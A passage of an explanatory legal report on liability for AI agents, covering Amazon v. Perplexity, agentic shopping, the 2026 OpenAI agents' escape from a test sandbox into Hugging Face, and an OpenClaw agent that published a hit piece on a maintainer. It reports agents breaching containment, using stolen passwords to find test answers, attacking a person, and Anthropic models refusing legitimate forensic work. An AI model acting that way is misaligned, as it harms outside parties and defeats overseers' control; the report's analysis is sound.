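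The panel's conclusion is less obvious than it may sound, because the definition it cited also counts companies as persons, and two persons can operate one tool together. Perplexity's servers determined the clicks used to buy the product the user had chosen. The route that the data took decided the case. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. An agent that shops from its developer's servers might count as trespassing where Comet does not, although the customer and Amazon would see the same purchase.

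The judges also read the CFAA narrowly because it carries criminal penalties, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The panel also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon argued, for example, that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, but a disappointed customer would probably blame the Assistant rather than Amazon.

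### What the court left open

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far, and said that a developer with more control over its agent might be treated differently. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The case also did not test the CFAA's intent requirement as a case about an agent that broke into a computer without instructions would.

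On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). Amazon also argued that the panel had reviewed Chesney's decision under the wrong standard and that its ruling could dominate an area with little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). The court refused to rehear the case on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

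The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had supported Perplexity's position, called the August ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. Amazon's objection still has some force, because a company that has repeatedly refused an agent access to its computers has a reasonable interest in enforcing the refusal, especially if the agent conceals what it is. The court ruled that a law against hacking was probably the wrong way to keep the Assistant out, but it did not require Amazon to admit it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

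Contract law may serve Amazon better. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop hiQ from copying public profiles. A district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. To win this way, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself agreed to its terms. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their agreements with Amazon, a claim known as tortious interference. Other possible claims include trespass to chattels (wrongful interference with personal property) and violation of the federal law against circumventing copyright protections.

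The ruling may also expose customers to lawsuits. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. In an added comment, Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. Few retailers would want to sue their own customers, but Goldman also worried that more websites would write restrictive terms and that people would break them without knowing it.

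Amazon returned to court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon could prove that those servers had contacted its own, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

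### Cheap searches and crowded markets

Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over a change that economists have tried to analyse more generally. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues start from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets shapes how firms and economies are organised. Buyers have to find prices, compare products, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side performs. Most of that cost is human time, and an agent can do much of the work very cheaply. For example, it could start negotiating with many owners at once in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

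They expect the largest gains where sellers profit from customers' limited attention, as with phone contracts that don't suit the people who sign them. An agent that compares every contract with its user's past calls would make that strategy less profitable. Advertising would also influence the agent less, which helps to explain why a retailer that sells advertising might not welcome such agents.

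Because agents can send requests so easily, they can also cause congestion. Suppose 10,000 shoppers each want one sofa, and each sends an agent to ask 200 sellers for a personal quote. The sellers receive 2 million requests for at most 10,000 sales. Each shopper gains from asking many sellers, but the sellers pay to answer. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who already receive floods of applications written with AI, which makes good candidates harder to find. They suggest restoring a small cost, such as a fee for each application or post.

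They also expect manipulation. Sellers could hide their real prices behind more complicated offers, and platforms could design pages to influence agents instead of people. Early agents have been easy to exploit. Desai and Riedl recount that when Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop in 2025, it turned down good offers, sold items at a loss and fell for customers' tricks about stocking tungsten cubes. Newer models are more capable, but the people trying to fool them have similar tools.

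The argument is a forecast, and Shahidi and colleagues say the net effect on welfare remains an empirical question. (One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though the paper gives only its authors' views.) They also acknowledge that many economists expected the internet to make prices converge, which largely didn't happen. Agents could even widen price differences if they match each buyer to a more specialised product.

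### Sites that block or charge

A website that can recognise an agent can block it without a court order. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September 2026, the day before it filed the amended complaint. Amazon told customers who had sent Muse to shop that an unauthorised agent violated its conditions of use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods.

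Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Desai and Riedl make the related argument that agents will be manageable because no purchase can go through without the seller's cooperation. Comet weakens that argument somewhat, since it bought from Amazon against the company's stated wishes, using the same pages as human customers.

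Other sites may prefer to charge agents for access. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites, introduced "pay per crawl", which lets site owners bill automated programs for reading their pages. Shahidi and colleagues see this as a way to make users pay for the traffic their agents cause. They distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's own agent usually works better on that platform, but may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. If large retailers block every outside agent, their customers will be able to use only the retailers' own agents.

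### Rules for paying

Payment companies have moved faster than legislatures. Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for purchases by agents in April 2025. Their systems give the agent a token that stands in for the card number. Mastercard's programme requires agents to register, and Visa's lets customers set spending limits. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a protocol in which a token works for only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A Google protocol published the same month adds a digitally signed record of what the customer requested or approved.

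These rules build on older protections. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* recounts a co-author's 2009 order of two DVDs from a seller on Amazon's marketplace, which never arrived. The co-author mainly worried that a dishonest seller now had the card number, but Amazon explained that it never passed card numbers on. A token similarly limits what a thief or a confused agent can spend. It does not prevent a mistaken purchase within the limit, such as the dozen eggs that OpenAI's agent bought for a *Washington Post* columnist for $31 in 2025.

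### A wrong $900 purchase

Suppose an American customer tells an agent to buy a washing machine no more than 24 inches wide for up to $900. The agent overlooks the width and uses the customer's credit card to order a 27-inch machine for $900. The seller delivers the machine as ordered, and it doesn't fit.

Under contract law, the seller has a strong claim to keep the money. Programs can form contracts, the customer gave the agent the card, and the seller had no way of knowing about the 24-inch limit. Courts sometimes release a buyer who made a mistake, but usually only if the seller should have noticed it or enforcing the sale would be grossly unfair. An order for a thousand pizzas, an example from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, might qualify, but one washing machine at its normal price almost certainly wouldn't. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some errors they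 make when dealing with a seller's program, but it does not clearly cover an error by the buyer's own program.

The card company probably won't help either. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the cardholder gave actual, implied or apparent authority for the use. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, but this seller did. The rule on unauthorised use refers to a "person" using the card, so courts may have to interpret that word for software, as the Ninth Circuit interpreted "whoever".

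The customer's remaining option is the shop's returns policy. If the shop charges a 10 per cent restocking fee and $80 for collection, the customer loses $170 instead of $900. In Britain and the European Union, customers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. American federal law has no equivalent for ordinary online shopping. The customer could ask the agent's developer for the $170, but software companies usually state in their terms of service that they don't guarantee their products will work perfectly.

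Small changes to the facts move the loss to someone else.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays in the United States |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the width limit | The customer, less whatever the shop refunds |
| The customer forgot to mention the width | The customer, less whatever the shop refunds |
| The seller's page gave the wrong width | The seller, and the customer can dispute the card charge |
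| The seller's own chatbot gave the wrong width | The seller, if an American court follows the reasoning in *Moffatt* |
| A fraudulent page tricked the agent into paying | Unclear, because it depends on whether the payment counts as authorised |

In the first case, the developer is best placed to prevent the mistake but is unlikely to pay for it. Few people would sue over $170, even if the same fault cost 100,000 customers a total of $17 million, and many terms of service prevent customers from suing as a group. This is the escape from suit that Shavell described. Retailers might act sooner because they handle the returns. They could refuse an agent that keeps ordering the wrong things, but only if they knew which agent placed each order.

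## The Hugging Face breach and who answers for it

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had told them to. Anti-hacking laws mostly punish people for what they knew or intended, and it was not obvious that anyone had known about the break-in or intended it.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, the test gives an agent hundreds of real software flaws to turn into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure everything they could do. The test was supposed to run in a sealed environment, but the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers.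 OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity. Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut the service down |
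| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

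### Who noticed

Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, partly with its own AI tools. It then tried to analyse the attack with two of Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but few hospitals or town councils could have done the same.

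OpenAI was slower, although the agents were running on its own machines. Some of its staff had seen an agent using the internet without permission as early as May. The discovery came on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert in the table. Staff investigated both alerts, but the people in charge of incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

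OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that two of them had been unaware of it. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May. That attack became public only after July, as did intrusions into Australian government websites.

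Institutions therefore did poorly at detecting these harms. The only victim known to have caught the agents promptly was a specialist AI company, and the developers found most of the other cases by reading their own records. An undetected intrusion still leaves evidence that investigators can find later, if somebody keeps the logs.

### Tracing the attack

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but could not identify the model that took them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the model was unknown until OpenAI came forward. According to the state of California, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI's technical report states that its own staff noticed suspicious activity and contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI realised what had happened only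 after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

Investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI without its help. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement, and it reportedly suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. The intruders had also searched for the answers to a specialised test, which few people would want. These clues would have left detectives with few suspects, but the proof was probably in OpenAI's logs.

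Once OpenAI had identified itself, it was unusually easy to trace the harm to someone who could be held responsible. OpenAI had built the models, started them and wanted the results, so it was the developer, deployer and principal, and nobody could blame a customer.

### Intent and recklessness

Each possible route to liability requires a different state of mind.

| Route | What someone must have known or intended |
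|---|---|
| CFAA, basic offence | The person intended the unauthorised access |
| CFAA, reckless damage | The person intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | The person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | The person knew the act was unauthorised, and intended to impair the computer or was reckless about it |
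| California's anti-hacking law | The person knowingly gained access, or caused it, without permission |
| Employer's liability | Nothing on the employer's part, but an employee must have done wrong |
| Negligence | Nothing, because failing to take reasonable care is enough |

Cohen and colleagues think the CFAA's clause on reckless damage could apply. A company that switches off the safeguards on a model told to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside, has arguably disregarded a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access itself must still be intentional, and OpenAI had set up a sealed environment to prevent it. A victim who sues for damages under the CFAA has the same problem, because they must show that somebody violated the statute.

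*United States v. Morris* (1991) is a weaker precedent for prosecuting OpenAI than it first appears. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required only that he intend the access. Morris had written his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to break into practice targets only.

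Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a customer's CFAA claim proceed after Porsche sent cars a remote software update that caused unintended damage. But Porsche meant to send the update. In both cases a person chose to enter the computer and was surprised by the result, whereas OpenAI was surprised that its agents had entered Hugging Face's computers at all.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user accesses the website and the agent is only a tool. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no outside user, so under this reasoning the user can only be OpenAI. That makes it fairly easy to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so intentionally. Perplexity's customers wanted to reach Amazon's pages, while nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted to reach Hugging Face's.

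One way round this is to look for intent in the agents themselves. They searched for secret answers and used stolen passwords to get them, which in a human would be good evidence of knowing trespass. Forlini reports that they ran every potentially destructive command in a mode that only simulates the result, but an intruder who avoids doing damage is still trespassing. However, a court that inferred a guilty mind from the agents' behaviour and attributed it to OpenAI would be treating them much like employees, and the Ninth Circuit has just called an agent a tool. Judges may not let claimants treat the agent as a tool to prove access and as an employee to prove intent.

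British law has a similar gap. HSF Kramer, another law firm, points out that section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers "causing an act to be done", which might describe someone who sets an agent running. But that person must still know that an unauthorised act is taking place, and recklessness again concerns only the consequences. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. It also expects the next company in this position to find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the outcome.

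### Carelessness, employers and AB 316

A negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, and HSF Kramer expects claims for losses to raise fewer conceptual difficulties. A claimant could start with OpenAI's decision to resume tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could answer that it had first removed the agents' access and blocked the known weaknesses, although the agents then found another weakness.

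OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI left them off so that they would not hold the models back. An alarm that alerted staff without interfering with the agents would probably not have spoiled the measurement, so it seems OpenAI would have lost fairly little by adding one.

OpenAI's public defence is that "every major AI lab" has the same problem. American courts consider an industry's habits but do not treat them as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable because their tugs lacked radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Judges could similarly decide that the whole AI industry has been testing its models without enough care.

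A victim might still struggle to recover much. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak could not claim in negligence for purely financial losses. Hugging Face would have a better case than those businesses, because the agents entered its systems and it had to repair them. A customer who lost a day's work during the repairs probably would not.

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs it knew nothing about. HSF Kramer considers this rule untested for AI agents. A court would have to extend it to something that has no employment contract, earns no wages and cannot itself commit a legal wrong.

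California's AB 316, signed in 2025, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made roughly this argument when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the law does not create a new right to sue or remove the need to prove intent where a claim requires it. A claimant who relies on negligence still has to prove carelessness, and the company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame.

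Older law offers a stricter approach. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the owner liable although he had not been careless, because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. Courts have since narrowed the rule, and it concerns neighbouring land, but a hacking model in a sealed environment clearly resembles the water in the reservoir.

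Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have made a related proposal based on medieval English law about dogs. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that the proposal sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Low-risk systems with an owner are called Pomeranians, and dangerous ones are pit bulls. Systems without an owner are foxes if they are low-risk and wolves if they are dangerous. Farrar presents the July breach as a version of the wolf problem. The breach seems closer to an escaped pit bull, since OpenAI could be identified and was able to deactivate the model that had done most of the damage.

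Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what OpenAI should have known. But strict liability would make even careful hacking tests more expensive, and developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A developer that had to pay for every escape might test less and release models whose abilities it had not measured. A negligence rule reduces this risk because a careful tester owes nothing, but only if courts can decide what counts as careful testing, and they have little to guide them yet. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they were relying on. Such records could eventually give courts a standard.

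### The suits and inquiries

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. The two companies have worked together since July, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders use its models' hacking abilities. They may have more to gain from cooperating. But liability usually depends on victims bringing claims, and in this case others have had to bring them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST wants a court order, not damages. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law,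 which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, and argued that it met this requirement because it had diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI's people caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". American courts generally find wilful blindness when someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts they received, which suggests carelessness more than deliberate avoidance, although internal emails could change that assessment. LASST has requested an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without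 permission or causing such access. OpenAI could say that it never knowingly does so, and the same dispute about knowledge might recur after the next escape.

California sued on 16 November and mostly avoided the question of intent. In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also accused the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. That claim concerns statements by people at OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on the agents' state of mind.

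The state's other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. Public nuisance traditionally meant acts such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Californian cities and counties used the claim against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in an opioid case in 2021. The claim suits a danger that poses a small risk to each person with a computer, since private suits over such dangers usually fail.

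Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the complaint, which is more precise, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may never have affected an outsider. California says OpenAI refused to give full details and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, but OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. A judge may have to decide what OpenAI must hand over.

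City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported in August that a coalition of 15 states was demanding more transparency from OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* describes letters that members of a Senate subcommittee sent to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry under its existing consumer protection powers. No court appears to have ruled on either lawsuit by early December.

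### What the breach has cost OpenAI

OpenAI has not yet had to pay a penalty over the breach, and the size of any penalty will depend on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control counted as a violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If a court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers about its safeguards, and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court order about how OpenAI runs its tests might matter more than either penalty.

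OpenAI changed some of its practices before anyone sued. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had done most of the hacking, and tightened controls on its research systems even though this slowed its work. It asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. It also plans to monitor future tests more closely. These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether they work, and OpenAI could relax them if a rival pulled ahead. Making OpenAI pay would at least put the cost on the party that can prevent such attacks most cheaply, since every website would otherwise need its own defences.

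Lawmakers have made less progress with the underlying rules. AB 316 was in force before the breach, which is rare for a law on a new technology, but the anti-hacking statutes still require the same states of mind. A June 2026 executive order directed federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it didn't change what prosecutors have to prove. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026), Rossini concludes that important gaps in liability remain, especially for developers.

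### Depending on disclosure

There is a good case that existing institutions coped. LASST sued ten weeks after OpenAI identified its models, and California sued seven weeks after that, whereas Congress took decades to deal with steamboats. Both suits rely on statutes written without AI agents in mind, and California already had a relationship with the company through its supervision of charities. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the state negotiated a promise from the company to put safety first (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

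But the officials knew whom to sue because OpenAI had told them. The figure of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered would have had nobody to complain about. So far the breach shows that courts and attorneys general can act quickly against a rich company that has identified itself. It is little evidence that they could have found the company on their own.

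Lawsuits against developers that disclose incidents may also discourage later disclosures. Suppose disclosure costs a developer $50 million in legal bills and delays, while getting caught in a cover-up costs $500 million. A developer that cares only about money will stay silent if the chance of discovery is below one in ten. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chance was probably well above that, because a capable victim had kept detailed records and called in law enforcement. Where the affected organisation had noticed nothing, the chance may have been close to zero. Anthropic disclosed those cases anyway, so money is evidently not the only consideration. Its staff might have talked, and a company that markets itself on safety has a reputation to protect.

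A legal duty to report such incidents, like the one the European Union places on developers of the most powerful models, makes it riskier for a company to stay silent. The duty works best when someone outside the company can check the report and punish an incomplete one, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits. OpenAI needed no permit to run its hacking tests, and when California asked for OpenAI's records of the other incidents, the state received mostly blog posts and redacted messages.

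## Agents without a traceable owner, and whether agents respond to rules

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. But in February 2026, another AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and for about six days nobody knew who was running it. A court can't order anyone to pay until it knows who they are. In such cases, institutions have to find the person running the agent or find a way to influence the agent itself.

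### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that appeared in late 2025 and turns a language model into an agent. OpenClaw runs on a computer the user controls and connects the model to files, programs and online accounts. The user can choose a commercial model accessed over the internet or an open-weight model running on the user's hardware. OpenClaw stores the agent's instructions and memories in ordinary text files, including one called SOUL.md that describes the agent's character. The agent reads these files when it starts and can rewrite them. It can also set itself reminders, so it can keep working when nobody has sent it a message.

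*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 2 million monthly users by March 2026. Users could add abilities to their agents from a public registry of over 10,700 "skills", which anyone could publish. More than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where agents post and reply to one another, though only about 90,000 were active when researchers studied it. The researchers saw agents specialise in roles and form norms, but only 6.7 per cent of the agents' attempts to solve tasks together succeeded.

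Security was poor. Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens that agents use to prove their identity, and attackers planted 1,184 malicious skills. More than 135,000 OpenClaw installations in 82 countries were exposed to the public internet.

Ruan also tried to measure how well this ecosystem governed itself. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, manage conflict and preserve its values. Ruan divided these functions into 64 narrower ones and searched public documents for evidence of each. At most 19 per cent, or about 12, were present, though the figure ranged from 17 to 30 per cent under different assumptions. Most of those present were technical infrastructure, and nothing coordinated them.

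The percentage depends heavily on the checklist. One of Parsons's categories is "kinship and socialisation", which a human society needs but software may not. The count also concerns the ecosystem's own institutions, so it is weak evidence of whether an ordinary court could deal with a user whose agent did harm.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program that people download about 130 million times a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh explains that coding agents had sent the project a surge of poor submissions. The maintainers therefore required that a human who understood the changes vouch for any new code.

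*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how Shambaugh rejected a minor performance improvement from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. It had searched his earlier contributions and used them to argue that he was a hypocrite. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed responsibility.

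The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published much of the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The SOUL.md file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but no instruction to attack anyone. The operator let the agent run for six days after the attack and never explained why.

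Shambaugh thought it 75 per cent likely that the agent had written and published the post without instructions. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. He gave a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human had been pretending to be an agent. People often did this on Moltbook, where an early study from Tsinghua University attributed 54 per cent of activity to humans posing as bots.

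Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed "John Doe" for libel and asked a court to order GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, to hand over the email and internet addresses linked to it. American courts usually require some evidence for the claim first, and the process can cost thousands of dollars. It fails if the operator used a disposable email address and hid their internet address. GitHub would probably have been immune, because federal law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post.

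### Open models and digital wallets

A company that sells access to a model normally has an account and payment details for each customer, and it can close the account of anyone who misuses the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home leaves the developer no such record and has no account to close. Rathbun's operator partly achieved the same effect by switching between companies.

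Payments used to be a more reliable way to trace an owner, since a bank has to know who its customers are. A cryptocurrency wallet needs only a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate in moments. An agent with a wallet can receive payments and rent a server without a bank account. *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) describes a hypothetical trading organisation made up of such agents, with anonymous human owners. Regulators assume that they can identify a decision-maker, compel that person to obey and act within a jurisdiction. They could do none of these things with such an organisation.

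Wallets are less anonymous than this suggests. Most blockchains publish every transaction, and people generally need an exchange that checks their identity to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In 2021 the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers.

American courts have also dealt with an organisation that had nobody formally in charge. Ooki DAO ran a cryptocurrency trading service, and its token holders made decisions by voting online. The CFTC sued it in 2022 and delivered the legal papers through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum, which a federal court accepted. When nobody appeared to defend the case, the court imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered the website to close. The CFTC got money more easily from the people behind an earlier version of the service, whom it had identified and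 who settled for $250,000.

### Identifiers and registers

Number plates let police trace a car to its owner, and several researchers want something similar for agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, which a website or another agent could use to look up details such as who deployed the system and whether it had caused trouble before.

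Registration adds a public body that records the link between the identifier and a legally responsible person. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what legal infrastructure would give agents in a market an incentive to behave well, and a register like the one for companies is an obvious candidate. Existing technical protocols can confirm that an agent had permission to enter a system but, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, they can't establish who is responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person and lets that person's authorisation be withdrawn.

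In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) explains why an agent must be traceable to a person or organisation. Human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, but an operator can copy or replace an agent. Banning MJ Rathbun would have little effect on an operator who could restart the same software under another name an hour later.

The main objection is that the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to register. Businesses could respond by turning unregistered agents away. A bank could refuse their payments, and a software project could refuse their code. That would give honest operators a good reason to register and might have stopped Rathbun's submission, but not the blog post, which needed only a company willing to host a web page. Websites would also have to recognise unregistered agents, which is hard when an agent uses a customer's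 browser, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows.

Thieves could also steal identifiers. Anyone who obtained one of the exposed Moltbook tokens could have posted as somebody else's agent, and a register would then have led investigators to the wrong person. Some people, such as journalists investigating a company, also have good reasons to run agents anonymously. A register that officials could open only with a court order would protect them better than a public one, though victims would wait longer to learn who owned an agent.

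### The corporation as a precedent

The law has made artificial entities answerable before. A corporation has no body to imprison, so legislatures gave it a registered name and an address for legal papers, and let it own property that a court could seize. Courts also came to treat its employees' actions and intentions as its own. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its employees had given to a customer. A similar rule for AI agents would fill the gap in intent that the Hugging Face breach exposed, although under current law an agent, unlike an employee, can't commit a crime.

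Limited liability attracted investors because shareholders could lose only what they had put in. It also left some victims unpaid. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian badly injured by a taxi sued William Carlton, who allegedly owned ten taxi companies. Each company had two cabs and only the minimum insurance, $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that splitting a business in this way was not enough to make Carlton pay personally.

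An operator could do the same with agents. Suppose someone sets up 100 companies, gives each one an agent and $1,000, and regularly withdraws the profits. If one agent does $200,000 of damage, the victim can collect half a cent on the dollar while the other 99 keep operating. This is the judgment-proof problem, but created deliberately. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay, in proportion to their holdings, for harm that their company could not cover. Legislatures have generally preferred to require insurance in dangerous trades, which could also work for agents if the minimum coverage is high enough.

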